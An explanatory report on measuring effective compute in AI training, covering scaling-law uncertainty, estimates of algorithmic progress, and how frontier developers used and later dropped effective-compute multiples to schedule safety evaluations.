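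Tests on ordinary statistical data show that uncertainty intervals can become unreliable outside the range of the data used to fit them. In *Engression* (2023), about 95 percent of the training points fell within the 95 percent intervals of most methods, but outside the fitted range, the intervals of three of the four methods contained far fewer points. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) found that no standard method it tested, including conformal versions, guarantees coverage when extrapolating. Its own method kept its coverage by giving wider intervals, but it relies on an assumption about how sharply the curve can bend outside the data, and nobody can check that assumption beforehand.

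### Too few large runs

A conformal 95 percent upper bound needs at least 19 past errors. With seven, using the largest error as the bound gives only 87.5 percent coverage. Tests on much larger models rarely provide 19 errors. The benchmark that Bryant and Liu use for distant extrapolation has seven runs, with 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the largest fitted run. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* had five runs. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tests its law on a single run at 8 times the fitted compute. It then uses the law to estimate that a new design would be equivalent to 2.7 times the compute at 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 8,000 times the compute of the test run.

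A handful of successful forecasts is weak evidence that an interval is as reliable as claimed. If a supposed 95 percent interval really contained only 80 percent of results, seven results in a row would still fall inside it about a fifth of the time. A forecaster would need 59 successes in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that an upper bound holds at least 95 percent of the time, which is the 95/95 rule used in nuclear safety.

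There are not 59 comparable frontier runs. Epoch AI expected ten models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, but even those would come from several companies with different training methods. The best-known forecasts for large models, for GPT-4 and Llama 3, were point forecasts, so they did not test an interval. A developer could build a private record by registering an interval before every large run, but at a few runs a year, reaching 59 would take more than a decade, and its training methods would change many times in that period.

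## How could effective compute be measured?

A developer that schedules its evaluations by effective compute can avoid some of these problems, because it doesn't have to predict a score, only notice when effective compute has grown by the chosen factor. But that growth is hard to measure. A developer can count its chips and the hours they ran, but to find effective compute it must estimate how much compute an older method would have needed for the same result, often at a scale where nobody has run that method.

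### The definition

The definition needs a reference method, meaning a complete training recipe that stays fixed, and a measure of performance. Take pretraining loss as the measure, and let L_R(C) be the loss that the reference method reaches with C FLOP. If a new model reaches a loss of L* with C_new FLOP, its effective compute C_eff is the solution of

L_R(C_eff) = L*

and its efficiency multiplier is

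M = C_eff / C_new

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference method follows

L_R(C) = 1.80 + 0.40 × (C/10²²)^(−0.15)

and that a new model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP ends with a loss of 1.97. With the same compute, the reference method would have reached 2.00. To get to 1.97, it would have to bring the part of the loss above the floor down to 0.17, so (C/10²²)^(−0.15) must equal 0.17/0.40, or 0.425. That happens at 300 × 10²² FLOP. The new model's effective compute is therefore 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its multiplier is 3.

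The threefold gain in compute corresponds to only a 1.5 percent fall in loss, so a small error in the loss greatly changes the multiplier. The multiplier would be 4.5 if the new model's loss were 1.96, and 2.1 if it were 1.98. Suppose the last fully evaluated model used the reference method and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the next evaluations are due after a fourfold rise in effective compute. An error of 0.01 in the loss could then determine whether the developer runs them.

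The first equation does not include the new model's actual compute, so once the model is trained, anyone who has its loss and the reference curve can work out its effective compute, even if the developer keeps the actual compute secret. The multiplier is mainly useful before training. For example, a developer that found a multiplier of 3 in small experiments and plans a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP can expect an effective compute of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

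### Why there is no single answer

This definition can give very different numbers for the same model, depending on the reference chosen. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a series of transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. The models all have the same mixture-of-experts design, and each uses more compute than the one before. The multiplier grows by about 63 percent a year if the reference is an LSTM (the leading type of language model before the transformer), but stays at 2 if the reference is an ordinary transformer.

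Both answers are right. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens with scale, so building larger transformers raises the multiplier even without a new invention. The choice of baseline would affect a re-evaluation schedule. If raw compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, the historical rate that Gundlach and colleagues use, effective compute quadruples in about 12 months when measured against the transformer and about 9 months when measured against the LSTM.

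Effective compute can also be undefined when the reference is old. Some methods stop improving at a certain level, and no amount of compute lets them match a new model that performs above it. The Pythia scaling law that levelled off at 14 percent on school maths problems would have this problem as a reference for GPT-4.

The choice of measure matters just as much. Measured by pretraining loss, the three Claude Sonnet models with identical loss would have the same effective compute, whereas a capability index would put the last one well ahead. Ivanov estimated how fast open models gain ability at a fixed loss and got much the same result with loss on code, web text or mixed pretraining data, so choosing a better text to measure loss on would not solve the problem. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute,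 though these models cost much more to run. A multiplier based on pretraining loss would not include that gain.

The multiplier can also be less than 1. A model with a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters and ten times as much training text would take the same compute to train, but its predicted loss with the refitted constants is 2.03 instead of 1.97. A well-proportioned model could reach 2.03 with about a sixth of the compute, so the small model's effective compute is only about 10²³ FLOP. A developer might still prefer the small model because it is cheap to run.

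### Measuring the gap in a laboratory

A laboratory that has both the old and new recipes can measure the multiplier by experiment. It trains models of several sizes with each recipe and tests them all on the same held-out text. It then plots loss against compute on a logarithmic scale and fits a curve to each set of models. The horizontal distance between the curves at a given loss gives the multiplier. The vertical distance, which is the difference in loss at equal compute, must first be converted using the reference curve.

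If the two curves are parallel, one number describes the gap everywhere. If their slopes differ even slightly, the multiplier changes with scale. Suppose the new method follows

L(C) = 1.80 + 0.34 × (C/10²²)^(−0.16)

so that its exponent differs from the reference method's by only 0.01.

| Actual compute | Loss, reference method | Loss, new method | Effective compute | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
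| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.598 | 2.510 | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 |
| 10²² FLOP | 2.200 | 2.140 | 3.0 × 10²² | 3.0 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.000 | 1.963 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.900 | 1.878 | 5.5 × 10²⁶ | 5.5 |

A laboratory that stopped at 10²² FLOP and assumed parallel curves would put the multiplier at about 3 or a little less, and would wrongly conclude that switching methods at 10²⁶ FLOP falls short of a fourfold checkpoint. The switch goes well past it. The difference in slope would be hard to see in the small runs. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP, lines with exponents of 0.15 and 0.16 that cross in the middle are never more than about 0.016 apart in loss, which is less than the typical difference Bryant and Liu found between repeated runs of the same model.

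Gundlach and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with LSTMs and transformers. They trained models of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters on web text and tuned the learning rate for each design at each of a range of sizes. With a shared floor of 1.9, they got

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

These rounded constants imply that an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP uses about 7 times the compute a transformer would need to match it. The ratio rises to about 49 for an LSTM trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP and about 340 for one trained with 10²² FLOP. The last two figures lie beyond the range of the experiments, but the measured ratio also grew within that range, from 7.9 to 29, as the loss to be matched fell.

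They also compared a modern transformer with a version without four later improvements. The exponents were 0.093 and 0.089, and they concluded that these improvements help about equally at every scale. That may be right, but it is less secure than it looks, because the difference of 0.004, taken at face value, would almost double the multiplier between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP.

A developer should compare whole recipes. Testing each improvement separately and multiplying the gains would be cheaper, but it can overstate the total. In the same experiments, the separate gains over the LSTM multiplied to 21.7 times, but the improvements together gave only 7.9 times, evidently because some of their effects overlap.

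Tuning both methods equally well is also difficult. A laboratory's engineers know their current method well and have little reason to spend weeks tuning an obsolete one. A badly tuned reference reaches a higher loss, which inflates the multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gaps they report. They mention an older training procedure that researchers had long thought much worse for transformers, until one study found settings that brought it close to the standard procedure.

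The largest problem for a frontier developer is that the reference curve at 10²⁵ FLOP has to be extrapolated from smaller runs, because no one will use that much compute on an outdated recipe just to see how it performs. In the worst case, extrapolations from Mlodozeniec and Frei's equally good fits differed by more than a factor of 64, or three fourfold steps.

A developer can shorten the extrapolation by comparing each generation only with the one before and multiplying the results. The previous recipe has already produced a large model, so its curve has a point near the scale of the comparison. But errors compound. If each of four comparisons overstates the gain by 25 percent, the total is about 2.4 times the true value. The comparisons must also be made at the same scale, since a gain measured at 10²⁰ FLOP cannot simply be multiplied by one measured at 10²⁵ FLOP.

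### Estimates from outside

Outsiders rarely have the recipes of frontier models, so they estimate the same gap from public results. The simplest approach is to fix a level of performance and track how much compute is needed to reach it over time. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute it took to train an image classifier as accurate as AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Over the same period, the original version of Moore's law would have given an elevenfold improvement in hardware.

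This method needs no fitted curve, and anyone with the code can repeat it. But it measures how much compute it takes to reproduce an old result. The 2019 models needed little compute to match AlexNet, and their advantage at that scale may not be the same at the scale of the best 2019 models.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a regression instead. They collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, and fitted a version of the Hoffmann formula in which parameters and data become more useful with time:

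L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β
N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))
D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ a reference year. The constants a and b say how fast progress in methods raises the value of each parameter and each token. The floor E is missing because their data could not pin it down, and they report that including it made no practical difference to the doubling times. The effective parameters double every T_N = ln 2/a years and the effective data every T_D = ln 2/b years. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the growth rates add, and effective compute doubles every

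T_C = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, for example, effective compute would double every 8.

In their March 2024 preprint, Ho and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 8.4 months from their preferred version of the model, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Their final conference paper gives 6.1 months, with a 90 percent interval of 3.3 to 11.3. When they pooled results from the different versions of the model they had tried, the median was 7.5 months, with a 95 percent interval of 1.7 to 22.5.

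The interval is wide partly because the best methods and the largest runs arrived together, which makes it hard to separate the effects of a 2022 model's recipe and its size in a regression. Gundlach and colleagues cite a critique by Whitfill (2025), who argues that correcting for this link could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues also say that their model cannot give reliable figures for short periods or for particular inventions, which are the figures a developer would most want after changing its recipe.

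Gundlach and colleagues make a deeper objection. The regression implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. In their own small experiments, the improvements they tested raised efficiency less than 10-fold in total, and adding other researchers' estimates for the rest still left the total below 100-fold. When they extrapolated their curves to the compute budgets of 2023, the total rose to 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the better balance of parameters and text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. The value of both changes depends on how much compute is used.

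If they are right, much of what looked like steady invention came from companies spending more on methods they already had. A trend in calendar time would then mislead a developer whose compute had stopped growing. But changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by a quarter moves their total to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even when the curve still has to pass through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The experiments are much stronger evidence that the multiplier depends on scale than they are for any particular 2023 figure.

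Neither study directly measured the effect of better training data. Ho and colleagues could not separate it from better use of data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it, but drew on other people's work to estimate a gain of no more than threefold, which they called highly uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested it directly. They took one open training recipe and one public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of progress in data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, compared with 3.7 for progress in model design over the same period.

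They compared models by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, because a model trained on one year's text has an advantage in predicting similar text, which makes loss an unfair measure. The benchmark scores were noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random starting points. The two kinds of progress were nearly independent, which suggests a combined gain of about 44 times, or a doubling every 13 months. This rate is near the slow end of the preprint's interval.

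Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Much of it made larger runs possible by keeping training from breaking down, and an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't measure that benefit. They also suspect that careful data selection helps small models more, because a large model has the capacity to learn from mixed text. The relative contributions of data and model design could therefore be quite different at 10²⁵ FLOP. Even so, a laboratory that compared architectures on fixed data would have missed most of the gain they found.

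Researchers apply the same idea to improvements made after pretraining and call the measure *compute-equivalent gain*. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much more training compute would have raised a benchmark score by as much as a given enhancement did. It covers tools, prompting, supporting software, choosing among several answers, and generating training data. Most of the enhancements had a gain of more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold, which are the two ends of the range that Heim and Koessler cited. These figures come from a review of existing results, and they vary by task. A web browser might help a lot with a research question and not at all with a logic puzzle, so a single multiplier for a model with a browser would be an average that depends on the choice of tasks.

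Benchmark indices average over many tasks, and outsiders can use them without knowing anything about a model's training. Suppose that, with the method held fixed, ten times more compute adds g points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A rise of Δ points then corresponds to effective compute growing by a factor of 10^(Δ/g). Epoch AI puts the rise in the best score since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and the rise among models without reasoning at 6. If g were 10, effective compute would be growing 25-fold a year at the first rate and fourfold at the second. If g were 15, it would be growing 8.6-fold and 2.5-fold.

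Both values of g are invented, and a real one would be hard to establish because developers seldom publish a series of models that differ only in compute. The growth also includes any increase in raw compute, so an outsider would have to divide by that increase to get the efficiency multiplier, and companies mostly keep it secret. If the first model to reach some score used compute inefficiently, the next model to match it will seem to show a large improvement, even if its training recipe is ordinary.

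### What the uncertainty does to a checkpoint

A developer that keeps its raw compute constant and has to repeat its evaluations after a fourfold rise in effective compute would do so after two doublings. That would take 17 months at the preprint's central estimate, but anywhere from 9 to 29 months across its 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months per doubling. Twelve months after the last evaluations, effective compute could have grown by a factor of anywhere from 1.8 to 6.3. The developer could not tell from the calendar whether the next evaluations were five months away or three months overdue, or whether either estimate was even roughly right.

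The uncertainty matters much less when raw compute is growing quickly, because the developer can measure that growth exactly. The table's last column assumes that raw compute doubles every six months, about the historical rate that Ho and colleagues cite.

| Version of the estimate | Months per doubling | Months to a fourfold rise, constant raw compute | Months to a fourfold rise, growing raw compute |
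|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 95 percent interval | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 17 (9 to 29) | 7.0 (5.1 to 8.5) |
| Final version, 90 percent interval | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 12 (7 to 23) | 6.0 (4.3 to 7.8) |

These intervals describe an average over about a decade of published models. One company's progress in one year can easily fall outside them, so a schedule based on the average is at best a fallback for a developer that has not measured its own multiplier.

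### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

There is already an example of slowly growing raw compute. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that some of the Claude models Anthropic trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes the company as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less", and notes McCandlish's clarification that the 10²⁶ figure covers both pretraining and post-training.

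The statement is qualified by "most", and Vladimir Nesov points out in the same thread that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. The statement also concerns single training runs. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, since developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

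Even with these limits, the disclosure casts doubt on raw compute as a guide to ability. A Claude model just under 10²⁶ FLOP would have used only about 2.6 times as much compute as Llama 3's flagship did in 2024. A checkpoint set at a fourfold increase in raw compute would not have required new evaluations between the two, although more than two years of progress separate them. The models come from different companies, so no single developer's schedule would have covered both, but the comparison illustrates how much a raw count can leave out.

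Kaplan expects the gap to widen. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. IT之家 reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he admits he cannot see their figures. If he is right, the same number of FLOP produces different amounts of effective compute at different companies, and a multiplier measured at one cannot simply be applied to another.

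Raw compute still has the advantage that a developer can calculate it before the run and an auditor can check it against chips and electricity bills. It is also one of the two factors in any advance estimate of effective compute, along with a multiplier for better methods. But if methods provide most of the improvement, the multiplier matters more, and its estimate has the wider uncertainty interval.

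### What a standard would have to fix

At present, two companies could both promise to re-evaluate after a fourfold rise in effective compute and mean different things. A usable standard would have to name the reference and preserve it in runnable form, including the code, training text, tokenizer, tuning procedure, and rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. It would also need a rule for replacing the reference when it becomes too old. When statisticians update a price index, they calculate the old and new versions side by side for a while so that they can link them. A developer could do that by measuring the same few models against both references.

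The standard would have to name the measure too. Loss per character on a fixed text that no developer trains on would work for pretraining. But it would not reflect anything done after pretraining, so the standard would need a second measure for the finished model, with specified tests, tools and amount of inference compute. When the two measures differ, the cautious choice is to use the one that shows the larger rise.

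A method for measuring effective compute would have to settle which improvements count. Patel and Han's results are a strong reason to include data. Synthetic data is harder to account for. If a large model writes the text that a small model trains on, the small model will appear extraordinarily efficient unless someone counts the compute used to generate the text. Counting it changes the multiplier but not effective compute itself, which depends only on the model's performance and the reference curve. A checkpoint should therefore use effective compute measured on the model wherever possible, and use the multiplier only for planning.

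The multiplier can change with scale, so developers would have to measure it at several sizes and report its value, its slope, and the size of the largest reference run. They would then calculate it for the planned model's compute, with an interval, and schedule evaluations using the upper end of that interval. In the example at the start, an error of 0.01 in the loss could raise the multiplier from 3 to 4.5, so the developer would run its evaluations now.

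## How have developers used effective compute to schedule evaluations?

Anthropic promised in September 2023 to repeat its safety evaluations at every fourfold rise in effective compute. OpenAI chose a twofold rise in December 2023, and Google DeepMind chose a sixfold rise in May 2024. By the end of February 2026, all three developers had dropped their multiples.

### The original rules

Anthropic (2023) set out its rule in version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Claude 2, the company's best model at the time, needed only level 2 safeguards. A model needed level 3 safeguards if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time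 on tasks testing for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

Anthropic promised to have level 3 security ready before it trained a level 3 model, so it needed to know when a model was approaching that level. It would test for the next level's dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. It would also test every three months, because better fine-tuning and tools could improve a model without more training compute.

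The policy defined effective compute as roughly the compute that training would have taken without improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. Anthropic planned to track it through measures such as loss on a test set. Loss doesn't fully match the definition, which also counts fine-tuning improvements that leave pretraining loss unchanged. The three-month rule partly made up for this.

Anthropic also said it needed a buffer between its warning tests and the level of ability it was worried about, because models come in discrete sizes and serious tests, which usually require fine-tuning, take a long time. A developer can therefore easily train past a threshold it meant to stop short of. Anthropic aimed for warning tests that a model would fail at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous.

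Suppose a model would become dangerous at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, and the warning tests should detect this at 10²⁵. In the worst case, a model just below 10²⁵ shows no warning signs, and the next tests come just below 4 × 10²⁵. Its effective compute can then grow by another factor of 1.5 during the tests before it reaches the dangerous level. If the buffer were fourfold instead of sixfold, the model would reach that level just as the tests began.

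Anthropic did not derive either number. It suggested that higher safety levels might need evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, or a larger buffer to allow for the pace of progress in post-training.

If a model showed warning signs, Anthropic would activate the next level's security before continuing, or pause training if that security wasn't ready. If Anthropic found the tests had been too cautious, it could write new ones and update the policy. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. Before each run, Anthropic would also forecast the model's capabilities, including the chance that the model would reach the next level. These forecasts were meant to inform executives and the board and were not binding.

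OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for evaluations before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any significant change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI didn't define effective compute, explain why it chose a factor of two, or specify the size of a buffer. In a summary quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI described the rule more narrowly, with evaluations at every doubling "during training runs".

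OpenAI gave forecasts more weight than Anthropic did. It promised to strengthen its security if a model had reached, or was forecast to reach, "high" risk in areas such as cybersecurity. In one of its examples, researchers discover a much better prompting technique, and new scaling estimates show that a model still in training will reach "critical" cyber risk within six months. OpenAI in this scenario stops developing the model until adequate safeguards are in place, even though no test has yet found the dangerous ability.

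In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned "early warning" evaluations with an adequate safety buffer but did not specify the buffer's size. A sixfold step would need a ninefold buffer to leave the same room for testing as Anthropic's rule, which uses a fourfold step.

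The South Korean internet company Naver adopted a similar rule in its 2024 safety framework. It planned to evaluate its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold, and treated the amount of compute as an indicator of performance.

### From a multiple to a date

A multiple doesn't directly tell anyone how often evaluations will happen. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by g^t in t years, so an m-fold checkpoint comes every

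t = ln m / ln g years

With g = 12, a fourfold rise takes 1.386/2.485 = 0.56 years, or almost seven months.

In a footnote to version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the compute used for frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year and that better algorithms contributed another 2.8-fold. It informally estimated that post-training contributed about threefold more. Multiplying the first two figures gives growth of about 12-fold a year, and including post-training gives about 35-fold.

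| Growth in effective compute per year | 2-fold step | 4-fold step | 6-fold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (better algorithms only) | 8.1 months | 16.2 months | 20.9 months |
| 12 times (with growing raw compute) | 3.3 months | 6.7 months | 8.7 months |
| 35 times (with post-training as well) | 2.3 months | 4.7 months | 6.0 months |

Because growth in effective compute compounds, a developer that wants to test twice as often needs to lower the multiple that triggers testing to its square root. A fourfold threshold would become twofold, and a sixfold threshold would become about 2.4-fold.

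The difference between the last two rows affects whether the buffer is large enough. Suppose a developer measures effective compute by pretraining loss, which misses gains from post-training, and tests only when that measure has risen fourfold. At 12-fold growth a year, this takes 6.7 months. If post-training adds another threefold a year, effective compute actually rises about sevenfold in that time, which exceeds Anthropic's sixfold buffer. The calendar rule limited the problem because effective compute growing 35-fold a year rises only 2.4-fold in three months.

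All of these intervals are based on steady growth between one model and the next. But a company's best model improves in steps, so several checkpoints can fall within a single training run and then none for months.

### Evaluating during a run

Suppose a training run lasts 16 weeks at constant speed, and the last fully evaluated model had a twentieth of the effective compute planned for the new one. If effective compute rises in proportion to the computing done, a rule that requires evaluations at each twofold increase in effective compute would require them after about 1.6, 3.2, 6.4 and 12.8 weeks. A fourfold rule would require them only after about 3.2 and 12.8 weeks, and a sixfold rule only once, after about 4.8 weeks.

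The early checkpoints leave little time for testing. If the previous model was just below Anthropic's warning level, the new model would be dangerous once it reached six times the previous model's effective compute, which happens after 4.8 weeks of training. The fourfold checkpoint comes after 3.2 weeks, so the developer has 11 days to finish its tests if training continues. Tests for specific dangerous skills can take longer, so the developer might have to pause the run to be safe.

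Tests on an intermediate model may also underestimate what the finished model can do. Anthropic warned that an intermediate model might not have gone through slow or expensive stages of fine-tuning, and that performance might not rise in line with compute during a run. It promised to fine-tune intermediate models before testing them, and relied on the buffer to cover some of the remaining difference. At high safety levels, it might apply the full fine-tuning process each time. OpenAI planned to test both the base model and versions fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse in question.

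An unfinished learning-rate schedule can also delay the checkpoint, because it raises an intermediate model's loss. On the invented reference curve from the discussion of measurement, a loss of 1.97 corresponds to an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the unfinished schedule adds 0.02 to the loss, the curve gives only 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer relying on that estimate would test much too late.

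One remedy is to copy the intermediate model, train the copy briefly with a falling learning rate, and then evaluate and fine-tune it while the main run continues. This uses some extra compute but shows much more accurately what the model can already do.

### Models that stayed below the trigger

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, three months after Claude 3 Opus. In an internal test that involved fixing bugs or adding features in real software projects, the new model solved 64 percent of the problems, compared with 38 percent for Opus. But Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached the fourfold increase in effective compute that would trigger a full round of evaluations.

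This is a large gain for a model judged not to need new evaluation. In the invented example used earlier to calculate margins, scores rose by 0.6 logits for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a fourfold increase would raise a score of 38 percent to only about 47 percent. The result shows that a model can become far better at an important task without an averaged measure rising enough to require new tests. It doesn't show that Anthropic measured effective compute wrongly, because nobody outside Anthropic knows the corresponding rate for its coding test, and coding may have improved more than other abilities.

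Anthropic ran safety tests on the model anyway, and its updates page for the policy refers readers to an overview of that assessment. But a company that did only what a fourfold rule required could have released the model without a full evaluation.

The weakness was clearer with later models. By Kaplan's figures, pretraining loss did not fall between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the later model was much stronger. Effective compute measured by that loss had not grown in eight months, so only a calendar rule would have required new tests. OpenAI's o1 likewise had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. A rule requiring tests at each doubling of effective compute, measured by loss, would not have applied to o1, but OpenAI's separate clause about algorithmic breakthroughs should have covered a new kind of reasoning model.

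Outsiders can seldom check any of this because developers rarely publish effective-compute figures. In its August 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic stated that the model met neither the fourfold criterion nor the calendar criterion relative to Opus 4, but gave no number. OpenAI came closest to publishing a figure in its first system card for GPT-4.5, in February 2025. It reported that the model improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than tenfold, but did not explain how this related to effective compute. If the two were the same, the twofold rule would have required at least three rounds of evaluation between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 was weaker than o1 on the capability indices.

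In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the calendar rule's three-month deadline. It said the extra time had let its teams improve how they drew out the model's abilities.

The three-day delay was trivial. More seriously, Anthropic admitted in the same review that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. Most of the post-training enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Leaving out one enhancement of that size could use up nearly all of a sixfold buffer. Anthropic still thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

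Anthropic also failed to design the evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, so its schedule there relied on a margin that the evaluations had not shown to exist. Anthropic could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it used empirical observations and rough predictions. It argued that this posed minimal risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but expected that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

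### How the rules changed

Anthropic revised its policy in the same month. Version 2.0 kept the fourfold trigger but extended the calendar interval from three months to six. Anthropic explained in the change log that the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and over developing better methods. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because, it said, the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer it needed.

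The revised process began with a preliminary assessment, in which Anthropic would use automated tests to check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully evaluated. A model met this standard if its effective compute in areas relevant to risk had risen at least fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques had accumulated. Anthropic measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no better metric. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order it. A full assessment and the decision based on it would ideally take about a month.

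This version also defined effective compute more clearly. A K-fold increase meant that a pretrained model had improved on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have if trained with K times the compute. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. Performance on that mix is a better guide to dangerous abilities than a general average. But Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and warned that it might replace the metric.

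Anthropic doubled the calendar interval between evaluations to six months. By its own estimates, effective compute including post-training grows 35-fold a year, so it would rise 5.9-fold in that time, almost exactly the size of the buffer that Anthropic removed in the same revision. With another month for testing, the rise would be about eightfold. The fourfold trigger would usually come first when raw compute was growing quickly, but a model that had improved mainly through post-training would not set it off.

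Anthropic also used effective compute to restrict training and to define a capability threshold. If a model fell just short of a capability threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute. If a model needed level 3 security that the company didn't yet have, Anthropic would pause the pretraining of any new model that matched that model's effective compute. The threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research was growth in effective compute of about 1,000-fold in a year, or roughly two years of progress at the historical rate of 35-fold a year.

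Google DeepMind was the first of the three companies to drop its multiple. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it promised instead to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", and whenever one might represent an exceptional increase in capabilities. It kept the early warning evaluations and said it might run them more often, or make them more sensitive, if rapid progress made the buffer inadequate. The changes it highlighted at the time concerned security, deployment procedures and deceptive models. It did not restore a multiple in the third version that September.

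OpenAI now usually tests models when it deploys them, rather than during training as it did before. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), it evaluates any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold its safeguards don't already cover. Examples include every frontier model it plans to release, an AI agent that substantially extends the frontier even if only employees use it, and an update that brings an unexpectedly large capability gain. If OpenAI forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it will choose an intermediate model to evaluate during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

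OpenAI said it changed its approach to testing mainly because reasoning methods can unlock new abilities with less training than before. This allowed it to release better models more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up, with slower expert studies to check them. The explanation fits the problem with o1. But OpenAI now uses a forecast to decide whether to test a model during development at all, a decision that the twofold rule had partly automated.

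Anthropic kept its fourfold trigger until 24 February 2026, when it adopted version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under this version, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models' dangers and its safeguards every three to six months. It must publish an additional analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significant risks beyond those of its public models.

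Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in place by July 2026, has no effective-compute trigger, unlike the original rule, and no fixed point during training at which the company must evaluate an intermediate model. It gives no number for "significantly more capable." Effective compute remains only in an example that explains a threshold. In that example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, threefold from more compute and threefold from better algorithms, so doubling the rate of progress would make it grow 81-fold a year.

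| Developer | Original rule | Multiple dropped | Main triggers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 6-fold rise; three months of fine-tuning | February 2025 | Regular evaluations; exceptional gains in capability |
| OpenAI | Rise of more than 2-fold; major breakthrough | April 2025 | Deployments that might reach a threshold; forecasts of severe risk during development |
| Anthropic | 4-fold rise; three months | February 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months; significantly more capable models |

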